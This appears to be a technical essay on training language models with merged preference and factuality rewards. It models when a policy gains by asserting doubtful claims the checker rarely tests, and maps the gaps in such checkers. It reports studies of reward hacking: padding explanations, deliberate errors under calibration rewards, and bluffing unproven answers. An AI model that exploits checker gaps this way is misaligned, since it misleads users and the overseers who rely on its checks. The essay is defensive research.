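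Whether precision or the number of false claims matters more depends on how people use the answers. Someone who takes a single date from a biography of Varga benefits from higher precision. A museum that copies the whole biography into its catalogue will print more errors if the number of false claims rises, even if precision improves.

The choice of factuality measure also affects whether the two rewards conflict. A penalty based on precision agrees with preference training on Alpaca Fact, where the preferred answers also had higher precision, but conflicts with it on biographies. A penalty based on the number of false claims would have opposed preference training on both.

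Answer length is a poor substitute for either measure. Preference training made biographies 22% longer and increased their false claims by 31%, but it made FAVA answers 69% longer with only 4% more false claims. A developer who monitored only length would have worried most about FAVA, where the number of false claims hardly changed.

### Why added detail brings errors

The most likely explanation is that a model states the facts it knows best first and has to turn to less certain ones as it keeps writing. Zhao and colleagues call this facts exhaustion. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words, and checked each claim against Wikipedia and, if that failed, Google. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500.

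This seemingly mild decline in precision makes the number of false claims grow faster than the length of the biography. If the number of claims is proportional to the number of words, a 500-word biography contains between eight and nine times as many false claims as a 100-word one. With constant precision, it would contain five times as many.

The team also tested two other explanations. The first was that early mistakes might lead to later ones, so they altered the opening sentence of each biography (moving Harrison Ford's birthday from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, for example) and had GPT-4o continue. The rest of the biography was about as accurate as before, at 91.2% compared with 90.8%. The second was that writing a long text might itself make a model less accurate. But when the team asked for a 200-word section on a person's career, the section's precision stayed near 92.5% whether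 the section before it had 100 words or 400.

A test of facts exhaustion compared 400 words about one part of a person's life with 400 words split between two parts. Splitting the words raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points, with the largest gain, from 82.5% to 85.4%, for early life and personal life. The results favor facts exhaustion over the other two explanations, but they come only from GPT-4o, and the researchers could not directly observe which facts it knew. The study also varied the requested length, so it did not test preference training.

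Facts exhaustion would help explain why the same preference training lowered precision on biographies and raised it on Alpaca Fact. The starting model's Alpaca Fact answers were short, so it may have had many reliable facts left to add. It would run out sooner when writing about an obscure person. Lin and colleagues' examples fit this account. All three versions of the model (starting, preference-only and joint) wrote mostly correct biographies of Ji Sung, a popular South Korean actor. For Marianne McAndrew, an actress with a much smaller presence on Wikipedia, the preference-only model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the joint model gave less detail.

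Preference training can also increase false claims even when the chosen answers are more accurate than the rejected ones. In a pilot study with the smaller Llama-2 7B, the same team trained the model with DPO on pairs of biographies. A version of the model that could read retrieved Wikipedia passages wrote the chosen biographies, and the model without those passages wrote the rejected ones. The chosen biographies were more accurate (55.4% precision, against 39.1%), but training on the pairs raised false claims from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography and slightly lowered the number of true claims.

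The researchers' explanation is that the chosen answers contained facts the model had never learned, so DPO made it more likely to write that kind of detail without teaching it to get the details right. If so, removing every false answer from the chosen side of a preference dataset would not be enough to prevent false claims. Labelers who always pick the accurate, detailed biography of Varga could still teach a policy to invent details if the biography's author knew facts the policy had not learned.

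### Tests on newer models

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Qwen3, a family of open reasoning models released in 2025. They took the post-trained 8-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions and trained them further with GRPO on real user prompts that called for checkable facts. One copy of each model received only an LLM judge's 0-to-10 rating of overall quality. Other copies received only a factuality reward, such as VeriScore precision or the team's own pass-or-fail check of the whole answer.

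The table gives the percentage of claims counted as false in the evaluation. WildHallucination's questions cover people, places and other real-world subjects, many of them rare.

| | Starting model | Judge only | VeriScore only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, biographies | 76.2% | 80.4% | 51.7% |
| 8B, WildHallucination | 47.6% | 50.3% | 29.5% |
| 8B, average | 61.9% | 65.4% | 40.6% |
| 4B, biographies | 81.9% | 82.6% | 61.1% |
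| 4B, WildHallucination | 50.5% | 53.7% | 32.6% |
| 4B, average | 66.2% | 68.1% | 46.9% |

Judge-only training made all four results slightly worse, and the 0.7-point increase for the 4B model's biographies could easily be noise. The starting models had already been through a full course of training, so another round with a judge may have had less room to change them than in the Llama-2 experiment.

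These figures show that precision fell, but not whether the number of false claims rose. The 8B starting model made 30 claims per biography, about 23 of them false at its average error rate. At the judge-only model's error rate, 24 of 30 claims would be false. If that model made 28 claims instead, between 22 and 23 would be false, slightly fewer than at the start. The paper doesn't report how many claims the judge-only models made, so the number of false claims could have risen or fallen.

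The judge's reward also did little to raise measured preference. On AlpacaEval, the 8B model's score went from 54.7 to 55.0 and the 4B model's from 41.7 to 42.3. These scores are corrected for length, so they would not show any gain that came from longer answers. VeriScore-only training lowered the 8B model's score to 42.2. But in the Llama-2 experiment, factuality-only training had raised the win rate, probably because the starting model had no prior preference training and its answers were easier to improve.

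One example suggests why the judge did so little to discourage errors. When Chen, Asai and colleagues corrected a factual error in an answer, the judge's rating rose by only 0.1 on the ten-point scale. Whether a gain that small affects training depends on how much the judge's ratings of answers to the same prompt usually differ, which one example can't show.

Judge-only training did not increase errors on short questions. On two question-answering benchmarks where the models could reply "I don't know", the average share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 58.4% for the 8B model and from 68.7% to 67.2% for the 4B model. Lin and colleagues likewise found no significant differences among their models on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. If preference training had damaged the models' knowledge, short answers should have become worse too. The results fit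 better with the errors coming from the extra detail in long answers. If so, a developer who tests only short questions will miss them.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* reports a broader but cruder test, comparing seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters before and after ordinary DPO training. GPT-4o-mini graded each answer's factuality from 0 to 10, and any answer below 5 counted as a hallucination. On held-out prompts, the hallucination rate rose in five models, including Qwen2-7B (from 18.2% to 23.8%) and Gemma-2-2B (from 9.8% to 14.2%). It fell in the other two, Qwen3-8B (from 42.4% to 30.2%) and Llama-3.2-1B (from 43.2% to 40.0%).

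The two models that improved started with by far the highest rates, so preference training may have corrected bad answers faster than it added invented details. On AlpacaEval, the rate rose in six of the seven models and fell only in Gemma-2-9B. Several of these changes are tiny. Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 1.7% to 2.0%, or about two more answers out of 805.

In some of the same study's training pairs, the chosen answer was false and the rejected one was true. The researchers swapped the labels on those pairs and ran ordinary DPO again on five of the models. Four ended with lower hallucination rates than their starting models, and the fifth, Llama-3-8B, was within 0.2 points of its starting rate. The original labels on those pairs therefore seem to account for most of the harm in this experiment.

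Two features of the study weaken that conclusion. The researchers added synthetic false answers to the preference data, so such pairs may be rarer in ordinary datasets. GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training answers as true or false and graded the final ones, so part of the improvement could come from learning what that judge accepts. Because it gave each answer a single grade, the results also can't show whether the preference-trained models made more false claims per answer or more serious ones.

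## Calculating when a doubtful claim still earns reward

Training scores whole answers, but a policy chooses what to include one claim at a time. When it writes about Ilse Varga, it can state that she won a medal in 1934, write that she may have won one, or leave medals out. A short calculation shows which version the merged reward favors.

The calculation uses a simplified model that is not taken from a published paper. The model covers one extra claim that is true with probability p. Compared with leaving the claim out, asserting it raises the preference part of the merged reward by a, and hedging it raises that part by h. The factuality checker tests the claim with probability q. All rewards are in units of the merged reward, after weighting.

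The model makes four assumptions:

- Claims are independent, so an error in one makes an error in another no more likely.
- The gains a and h are fixed, however long the answer is and whether or not the claim is true.
- A hedged claim costs nothing, even if it is false.
- The checker labels every claim that it tests correctly.

None of these is quite realistic, and relaxing them changes some of the results.

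### A fixed penalty for each detected falsehood

The simplest factuality penalty subtracts a fixed amount c for every false claim that the checker finds. Asserting the claim then changes the merged reward, on average, by

a − qc(1 − p),

while hedging changes it by h. Asserting therefore beats hedging when

p > 1 − (a − h) / (qc).

The right-hand side is the assertion threshold, the lowest probability of being true at which a claim earns more reward stated flatly than hedged. The table applies invented values of a = 0.010, h = 0.004 and c = 0.04 to a claim with a 50% chance of being true.

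| Chance of a check (q) | Assertion threshold | Reward for asserting a 50% claim | Reward for hedging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | −0.010 | 0.004 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

Suppose the checker tests every claim about medals but only one in five remarks about a person's reputation. A policy that is equally unsure of both earns more reward by hedging the medal claim and stating the remark as fact. When the probability of a check, q, is 0.15 or lower, asserting a claim earns at least as much as hedging it, even if the claim is certainly false.

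This is enough to make the policy cautious about claims that are checked and confident about the rest, with no intent to deceive. The policy only has to distinguish the two kinds of claim and have some signal of how likely each claim is to be true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found such a signal in models' internal activations.

If the checker skips claims at random, the policy can respond only to the average q. If half the claims have q = 1 and half have q = 0.2, the average is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.75 for every claim.

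When the policy can tell the two groups apart, raising the penalty does not close the gap between their thresholds. To raise the threshold for remarks about reputation to 0.85, a developer would have to multiply c by five, to 0.2. The threshold for medals would then be 0.97, so the policy would hedge claims about medals that it was 95% likely to have right.

The threshold shows whether training favors asserting or hedging, and the KL term affects how far training shifts the model. For the 50% remark at q = 0.2, asserting earns 0.002 more than hedging. Chen, Asai and colleagues set β, the weight of the KL term, to 0.001 when they trained their 8-billion-parameter model. With that β, the best possible policy would multiply the odds of asserting rather than hedging by about seven. Actual training may stop well short of this, because 0.002 is tiny compared with the other reward differences between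 answers. If merged rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes about 5,000 samples of each wording for the difference to equal its standard error.

Changing either of two assumptions would make the policy stop hedging. First, some checkers may ignore the word "probably" and penalize hedged and plain falsehoods alike. Hedging a checked claim would then lose preference reward without reducing the penalty, so the policy would do best to assert medals with a probability above 0.75, which is 1 − a/(qc), and leave out the rest. Second, the same threshold applies if the preference reward scores a hedged claim below no claim at all. In both cases, the policy would flatly state claims with probabilities between 0.75 and 0.85 that it would otherwise have hedged.

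Checkers also reject true claims, such as a detail about Varga found only in a parish register. If the checker rejects 20% of the true claims it tests, mentioning a medal that Varga certainly won gains 0.010 and loses 0.008 on average. The net reward of 0.002 is half what a hedge earns, so the policy learns to hedge even claims that are certain to be true.

### A reward for precision

Under a precision reward, the cost of a false claim depends on the rest of the answer. Take an answer with T checked claims and an expected precision of P. Adding one more checked claim changes the expected precision by

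(PT + p) / (T + 1) − P = (p − P) / (T + 1).

If an answer's precision is P = 0.8 and a guess has probability p = 0.5 of being true, adding the guess lowers expected precision by 0.027 in an answer with 10 claims and by 0.007 in one with 40. If precision has a weight of 1 and asserting the guess adds 0.010 in preference reward, the guess raises the total reward only when the answer has more than 29 claims. If the policy could instead gain 0.004 by hedging, asserting the guess would be the better choice only above 49 claims. At 80 claims, even a claim that is certainly false lowers precision by slightly less than 0.010, so adding it still raises the total reward.

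This dilution depends heavily on the assumption that a is fixed. If the preference gain also shrank in proportion to 1/(T + 1), a gain of 0.010 at 10 claims would be only 0.0027 at 40, and the guess would not increase the expected reward in either answer. Longer answers favor guessing only when the preference reward for another claim falls more slowly than the precision penalty as the answer grows.

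Under a precision reward, the effect of a new claim also depends on how accurate the rest of the answer is. Llama-3.1-8B's biographies averaged about ten supported claims at a precision of 26%, which suggests about 38 claims in all. Adding one more claim with a 40% chance of being true would raise such an answer's expected precision by 0.0036. The factuality score alone would therefore reward adding a claim that is probably false.

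Chen and colleagues add 1 to the denominator of precision, which reduces the penalty for a guess, mostly in short answers. The penalty for the 50% guess falls from 0.027 to 0.019 at 10 claims but stays at about 0.007 at 40. Their formula also allows a bonus proportional to log(1 + F), where F is the number of supported claims. With a bonus weight of 1, the guess would add about 0.053 at 10 claims and 0.015 at 40. The bonus encourages guessing at both lengths because it exceeds the penalty, but it does not favor long answers because it shrinks with length slightly faster than the penalty does.

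Because the judge's verdict is either 0 or 1, an extra claim earns 0.010 from the judge at a weight of 0.1 only if it raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points, which is a lot for a single detail. To break even, the guess would have to raise that chance by 19 points in the short answer and by nearly seven in the long one. At a judge weight of 1, it would need only about two points in the short answer and 0.7 in the long one. A low judge weight therefore makes a single guess much less likely to increase the total reward, though a habit of adding many details could still win comparisons.

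### An all-or-nothing reward

Under a pass-or-fail check, one detected error costs the answer its whole factuality reward of 1. If the answer would otherwise pass with probability S, the extra claim lowers that probability to S × [1 − q(1 − p)]. Its cost is therefore

S × q(1 − p).

A checked claim with an even chance of being true adds an expected penalty of 0.45 when S = 0.9, but only 0.01 when S = 0.02. Once an answer is likely to fail anyway, further guesses add little to the expected penalty.

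Long answers reach that point quickly. The table shows how much adding the same 50% guess lowers each kind of reward when the checker tests every claim and each existing claim has an 80% chance of being true.

| Claims already in the answer | Fixed penalty (c = 0.04) | Precision | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.054 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| 40 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.00007 |

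The all-or-nothing reward discourages a doubtful claim most when the answer contains 10 claims and least when it contains 20 or 40. GRPO weakens this discouragement further in long answers, because a factuality score cancels out when every answer in the group receives the same one. If each answer has a 2% chance of passing (S = 0.02), there is an 85% chance that none of eight sampled answers passes, which leaves only the preference reward to train on.

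Under an all-or-nothing reward, training could push a policy toward either very short or very long answers, depending on how long its answers are at the start. If each claim again has an 80% chance of being correct and adds 0.010 in preference reward, an answer with four claims earns 0.45 in total, because it passes 41% of the time. An answer with 20 claims earns only 0.21, but one with 50 claims earns 0.50, nearly all of it from preference. Cutting a 20-claim answer to four claims therefore raises the reward, while cutting one claim from a 50-claim answer lowers it.

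The assumption that errors are independent matters more here than under the other rewards. Errors in real answers probably cluster, since a policy that has good information about Marie Curie's life will get most of its claims about her right. A 40-claim biography of Curie may therefore pass quite often, and a guess in it could still reduce the expected reward considerably. A guess would reduce it very little in a long answer about an obscure person such as Varga, where errors are already common.

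Chen, Asai and colleagues used their pass-or-fail reward without a preference term, so a is zero and a guess that might fail never increases the expected reward, however small the penalty. The calculation applies when a developer adds a preference reward to a pass-or-fail score.

### Estimating the four quantities

A developer can estimate a and h with the matched-edit test. The estimate of a is the average gain in preference score from stating a claim instead of leaving it out, multiplied by the preference weight. The same calculation for a hedged version of the claim gives h. The test works best with false claims that the policy actually makes. Repeating it on short and long answers shows whether the gains are fixed.

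When the judge returns only 0 or 1, the test measures a change in the win rate, and small changes take many comparisons to detect. A tester needs about 4,800 independent comparisons per version to estimate the difference between two win rates near 50% to within two percentage points. Using the same prompts for both versions usually reduces that number.

For a fixed penalty, the developer chooses c. For a precision reward, setting p = 0 in the formula shows that a claim that is certain to be false lowers the reward by P/(T + 1) times the precision weight. With P = 0.8 and a weight of 1, the reduction is 0.073 in an answer with 10 claims and 0.020 in one with 40. For an all-or-nothing reward, the developer needs S, the share of similar answers that pass.

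To estimate q, the tester inserts statements known to be false into ordinary answers and runs the checker used in training. The share it marks as false estimates the chance of detection that the penalty depends on, since claims the checker tests but wrongly accepts count as misses. Each kind of claim needs its own estimate, because checkers overlook some kinds more often than others. Inserting true statements as well gives the rate of false alarms.

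The estimate of q has to be fairly precise. If the checker catches 40 of 200 planted remarks about reputation, the estimate is 0.20 with a margin of error of about 0.055. With the other values above, the assertion threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.41. With 2,000 planted remarks and the same detection rate, the range narrows to between 0.18 and 0.31.

The developer can then test the model's prediction by having people check a sample of claims from before and after training. Claims that the policy states without hedging should be less accurate where q is low than where q is high, and the gap should widen with training. If it doesn't widen, one of the assumptions is probably wrong, or the difference in reward was too small to affect training.

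### Published penalties for guessing

Kalai and colleagues derive a similar threshold for test questions. They propose telling a model that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p exceeds t. A penalty of 1 therefore makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. For a threshold of 75%, the 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), has the correct figure.

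The fixed-penalty model converts to this scale by counting a hedge as 0 and an asserted true claim as 1. An asserted falsehood then loses, on average,

qc / (a − h) − 1

points. With the example values, the loss is 5.7 points for a claim that the checker always tests and 0.33 for one that it tests a fifth of the time. At q = 0.15 the loss is zero. The policy then faces the same incentive as a student whose exam gives no marks for blank answers and takes none off for wrong ones.

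Most published benchmarks work like that exam. Of ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers on a scale from 1 to 10, much as an LLM judge does in training. Under its grading instructions, admitting ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer containing false claims.

Their proposal states the penalty in the test question, so one model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. A policy trained on a merged reward is not given the values of q and c, so it can adapt to them only through training, and it may carry the resulting habits into settings where errors are much more serious.

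Telling a model the penalty does not guarantee that it will choose well. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and told them how errors would count. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative average scores, so they would have done better by declining every question. Having the model answer twice, and decline if it judged the two answers inconsistent, raised scores at every penalty. The models had not been trained on this scoring, so the result shows that they were overconfident but does not show that training with such penalties fails.

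For a biography, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting any answer with one or more falsehoods as an error, though they add that considering the number of errors would be natural. The first option, the all-or-nothing reward, sets a very high standard for long answers. Each claim in a 40-claim biography must be more than 98% likely to be true for the biography to have a better than even chance of containing no errors.

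All these schemes treat declining or hedging as safe. In the fixed-penalty model, a hedged invention still earns 0.004, so a policy could gain 0.2 by adding fifty statements about what Varga "may have" done. Making the penalty depend on the policy's stated confidence could prevent this, depending on the formula. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that give an answer and a probability that it is correct. It shows that under some reward formulas for this task, a model can increase its reward by making deliberate errors.

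Tan and colleagues analyze a formula that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts k times the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). With k = 2, a model that tries its best, has a 30% chance of being right and reports that chance honestly has an expected score of −0.12. It would do better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting almost no confidence, which scores about zero. With k = 1, the honest attempt has an expected score of 0.09, so it is the better choice. Tan and colleagues prove that the formula is safe for k up to 1, and they observed models exploiting unsafe formulas in training. Their proofs cover single answers that are definitely right or wrong, so extending them to a hedge inside a long biography would take further work.

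### Measured and unmeasured work

Economists have studied a related problem with employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model workers who divide their effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a teacher who teaches basic skills, which standardized tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which the tests don't. If the test is perfectly accurate and the teacher puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate of bonus pay for basic skills is

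B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on teaching basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on teaching thinking. C₁₂ measures how much harder one task becomes when the teacher does more of the other, and C₂₂ measures how quickly teaching thinking gets harder as the teacher does more of it. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best bonus is half of what it would be if the tasks did not compete.

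In a merged reward, accuracy on checked claims corresponds to the measured task and accuracy on unchecked claims to the unmeasured one. The assertion threshold describes the case where the two don't compete (C₁₂ = 0). The threshold for a remark about reputation depends on that remark's own q, so checking medals more strictly doesn't change it. In this model, a factuality penalty neither reduces nor increases the number of false unchecked claims.

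Unchecked falsehoods increase only if the two kinds of claim compete, for example because the preference reward favors a certain level of detail. Suppose the penalty makes the policy drop the eight invented claims from the long Varga biography, leaving 12. If the preference gain from one more claim rises from 0.010 to 0.014 because the answer is now less detailed, the threshold for remarks about reputation falls from 0.25 to zero. The reward then favors replacing invented medals with invented praise. Whether this happens depends on how the preference gain *a* changes with the number of claims, which the matched-edit test can measure.

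Competition between tasks can justify paying no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home builder whose client can measure punctuality but not attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail and the two tasks compete fully for the builder's time, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time. The parallel case for dropping the factuality penalty is much weaker, because their builder does some careful work without a bonus, whereas Llama-2 70B made more false claims after training on preference alone. A biography with a few false remarks about reputation also still has some value.

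Their other remedy is easier to apply. An employer can encourage an unmeasured task by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. For a policy, this means narrowing the gap between a and h. If h rises from 0.004 to 0.008 while a stays at 0.010, the threshold rises from 0.85 to 0.95 for medals and from 0.25 to 0.75 for remarks about reputation, without any change to the checker. If the checker never tests a claim, asserting it earns more than hedging until h reaches a.

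## Finding the claims a checker misses and how policies use them

A policy gains by stating a doubtful claim confidently when the checker is unlikely to catch it, so a developer needs to know which claims the checker misses. Planting known falsehoods shows how often the checker misses them, but only for the kinds of claim the tester thinks to plant. To find the others, someone has to read what the policy writes and follow each claim through the checker.

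Evidence on how policies use gaps in a factuality checker can be direct, analogous, or inferred. Direct evidence comes from training a policy to write long factual answers against such a checker. Analogous evidence comes from a different task where the reward has a similar gap, and inferred evidence rests on theory or calculation.

### Mapping the gaps

A gap map is a table showing which kinds of false claims the checker misses, and at which step. The procedure below is a proposal rather than an established test.

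1. Sample the policy's answers on famous and obscure subjects. Include answers from several stages of training, because a trained policy may make kinds of claim that the starting model rarely made.
2. Have a person mark every claim in each answer, including claims that the answer only implies. The annotator should do this before seeing the checker's output, since anyone who starts from the checker's list will tend to overlook what is missing from it.
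3. Have the annotator research each claim, using any source and with no time limit. The annotator records whether the claim is true, false or unresolved, and whether the answer hedges it.
4. Run the checker used in training and save its working: the claims it extracted, the ones it set aside, the documents it found and its verdicts.
5. For each false claim, record where the checker lost it.

The table gives an example of each kind of loss, all of them inventions about Ilse Varga.

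| Where the claim is lost | Example | What the saved output shows |
|---|---|---|
| Not extracted | "Varga, by then the museum's senior artist, drew mostly grasses." | The list has the grasses but not the seniority |
| Judged unverifiable | "Colleagues considered her the finest illustrator in Budapest." | The checker set the claim aside as opinion |
| No evidence found | "She won a medal in 1934." | The search found nothing about a medal |
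| Wrongly accepted | "She was born on 14 March 1891." | The evidence is about another Ilse Varga |
| True in its parts, misleading as a whole | "She left in 1931, the year the museum dismissed three employees for theft." | Both parts passed, but she had resigned to get married |

Whether the medal escapes depends on how the checker treats missing evidence.

Counting the checker's misses separately for each type of claim shows where the policy can make up claims without being penalized. The next table sorts 200 false claims by type, using hypothetical counts.

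| | Dates and awards | Remarks about reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Not extracted | 4 | 25 |
| Judged unverifiable | 0 | 50 |
| No evidence found | 68 | 12 |
| Wrongly accepted | 6 | 6 |
| True in its parts, misleading as a whole | 2 | 5 |
| Contradicted by the evidence | 20 | 2 |

A checker that penalizes every unsupported claim catches 88 of the 100 false dates and awards but only 14 of the 100 false remarks. With a 14% detection rate and the example values used earlier for the assertion threshold, asserting a remark earns a higher expected reward than hedging it, even if the remark is certainly false. The map also shows that a better search engine would not help catch the 75 remarks that never reach the search step.

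The annotator should also record the true claims that the checker rejects, because the policy is learning to leave them out.

A small map gives only rough rates. Forty answers with 25 claims each contain 1,000 claims. If a tenth of them are remarks about reputation and half of those are false, the map has 50 false remarks. A detection rate of 14% measured on those 50 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a gap, and the developer can then plant a few thousand remarks of the same kind to measure the rate more precisely.

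### Requiring support or looking for contradictions

VeriScore requires support for each claim, while the whole-answer check in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* flags only contradictions. The table compares the two rules on four claims about Varga.

| Claim | What the search finds | Rule that requires support | Rule that looks for contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was Hungarian (true) | Support | Accepts | Accepts |
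| She worked for a Vienna museum (false) | Contradiction | Penalizes | Penalizes |
| Her godmother was a baker (true, but only a parish register records it) | Nothing | Penalizes | Accepts |
| She won a medal in 1934 (false) | Nothing | Penalizes | Accepts |

The rules differ only when the search finds nothing conclusive, which happened for 42% of claims in the human check of VeriScore. Switching rules therefore changes the verdict on a large share of claims.

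A checker that looks only for contradictions tends to miss invented details about obscure subjects. In the hypothetical counts above, this rule lowers the detection rate for false dates and awards from 88% to 20%, which lowers their assertion threshold from 0.83 to 0.25. The check is also weakest where the policy knows least. Many sources would contradict a wrong award year for Marie Curie, but probably none would contradict one for Varga. A policy trained with this rule can learn to prefer details that are too obscure for any source to contradict.

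As described earlier, requiring support teaches the policy to drop obscure truths, such as the godmother, along with obscure inventions, such as the medal. The other rule lets the policy keep both. Neither rule separates the two claims, because the search returns nothing about either. Only more evidence, such as access to the parish register, can distinguish them.

### Checking fewer sentences

An experiment by Lin and colleagues shows what can happen when a checker covers less of each answer. Some sentences, such as "Of course", state no facts, and checking them might make the factuality score less accurate. They therefore had their fine-tuned model decide whether each sentence contained factual knowledge from Wikipedia, and calculated precision only on the sentences that did. They then used this score to choose new training pairs and trained the policy on preference and factuality together,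 as before.

The table compares this version with three others. It also shows the results of creating factuality pairs for all prompts instead of only those that called for facts.

| Prompts used for factuality pairs | Sentences checked | Biography precision | True / false claims per biography | Win rate over the preference-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 46.8% | 21.7 / 25.3 | 46.8% |
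| Factual | All | 45.0% | 23.7 / 30.3 | 51.7% |
| Factual | Factual | 42.9% | 25.5 / 36.8 | 51.3% |
| None (preference only) | None | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 50% (itself) |

Checking only the sentences classified as factual lowered precision from 45.0% to 42.9% and added 6.5 false claims to the average biography. That removed nearly all the benefit of the factuality pairs. The resulting policy made slightly more false claims than the one trained on preference alone, while its answers scored about as well with the judge as before.

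Lin and colleagues blame the sentence classifier, which they think was too inaccurate and added noise to the factuality score. In their examples, the classifier labeled the statement that the Commodore 128 succeeded the Commodore 64 as not needing a check, along with a sentence about skirmishes after the Boston Tea Party. It did the same for nearly every step of an attempt to solve x³ + 2x² − x − 1 = 0, including the false conclusion that 1 is a root (substituting 1 gives 1, not 0).

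The policy may also have exploited the classifier's omissions. The classifier skipped almost the whole mathematical solution, which suggests that some omissions are predictable from the text. If the highest-scoring answers had their errors in skipped sentences, training on them would teach the policy to put errors there.

The experiment is direct evidence that narrower checking can bring back false claims, but it is an inference that the policy moved its false claims to where the checker didn't look. Skipping sentences at random would also weaken the factuality score and could raise the number of false claims. The paper gives only totals, so it is impossible to see whether the extra false claims were in the kinds of sentence that the classifier skipped. The training method also limited what the policy could learn. DPO used pairs of answers that the starting model had already written, so the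 policy couldn't try out new ways of using the gap in checking and earn reward for them.

### Safe but unhelpful claims

A policy can also raise its factuality score by changing the claims that the checker does check, most simply by making fewer of them. An answer with one correct claim has the same perfect precision as an answer with 50 correct claims, and one claim is much easier to get right. Before using reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each prompt. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

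Answers don't always lose detail, though. When the same team continued training with reinforcement learning on precision alone, the number of supported claims rose to 30.0, even though the answers did worse with the judge. Adding a bonus for supported claims made the policy include more general truths that were less relevant to the question. A developer who watched only for shorter answers or fewer true claims would have missed the problem.

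The answer about Leon Wildes shows how correct but off-topic facts can earn reward. Suppose it contained one fact about Wildes (that he is an immigration attorney) and 19 correct facts about immigration law. It would have perfect precision, and so would an answer with only the first fact. But with the extra 1 in Chen and colleagues' denominator, the longer answer scores 20/21, or 0.95, and the shorter one scores 1/2, or 0.50.

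The same answer claimed that details of Wildes's work were not readily available, although he is well known for defending John Lennon against deportation. A claim extractor could easily miss a statement about what information is available, so the checker may have overlooked this false excuse while verifying the answer's long list of true filler.

Padding in a biography is hard to measure exactly because people disagree about what is relevant. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that makes it possible to calculate padding. A model explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. The program considers ten features of the request, such as the user's role, and software can identify exactly which ones determine each decision. The true score rewards an explanation for citing those features and no others.

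The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a flawed score, which checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision and did not penalize extra ones. After 150 training steps, one run had a flawed score of 0.940 on new cases, while its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Two runs trained on the true score reached 0.838 and 0.905.

In the two runs with the flawed score, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6, while the explanations became about ten words shorter. The models had learned to pad in a way that the score ignored, and a length penalty would not have stopped them.

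The size of the effect is uncertain. In the original experiment, training on the flawed score rather than the true one led to a loss of 0.218 points. In ten later runs with different software and settings, including a second model, the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, and it was more than twice its standard error in seven of them. The evidence applies to biographies by analogy, with extra features corresponding to filler claims.

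The study also bears on the choice between requiring support and looking for contradictions. Arunkumar and colleagues call a checker optimistic if it scores explanations above their true value on average, and pessimistic if it scores them below. After adjusting for how often each checker ranked a worse explanation above a better one, and for how many training steps gave any signal, they found that optimistic checkers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. The ratio was 3.2 in the replication, though with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

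Looking only for contradictions is the optimistic choice for obscure inventions. If the result carries over to biographies, a developer who can't decide should require support and accept the loss of some obscure truths. But pessimistic checkers could also do harm. When one had a 15% chance of misreading each feature, the true score ended at 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs, about as low as with padding.

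### Rewarding a claim without proof

Unchecked claims give a policy a different advantage, because they earn preference reward with no risk of a penalty. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study a simple version of the choice between checked and unchecked claims. A model reads a Python function and says whether it is correct. The answer "correct" always earns b and is never checked. To answer "buggy", the model must give an input on which the function fails, and it earns r only if a test confirms the failure.

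On a buggy program, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r with probability p, the share of the model's proposed inputs that really do expose a bug. Honesty has the higher expected reward when

p × r / b > 1.

If a model's proofs succeed 77% of the time, the reward for a proven answer has to be about 1.3 times the reward for an unproven one. With equal rewards, training favors bluffing even though the model can usually prove the truth.

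Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven combinations of model and task with GRPO: four with logic puzzles, two with code and one with school mathematics. In the logic puzzles, which replace code, the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. In the mathematics task, "I don't know" was the answer that needed no proof.

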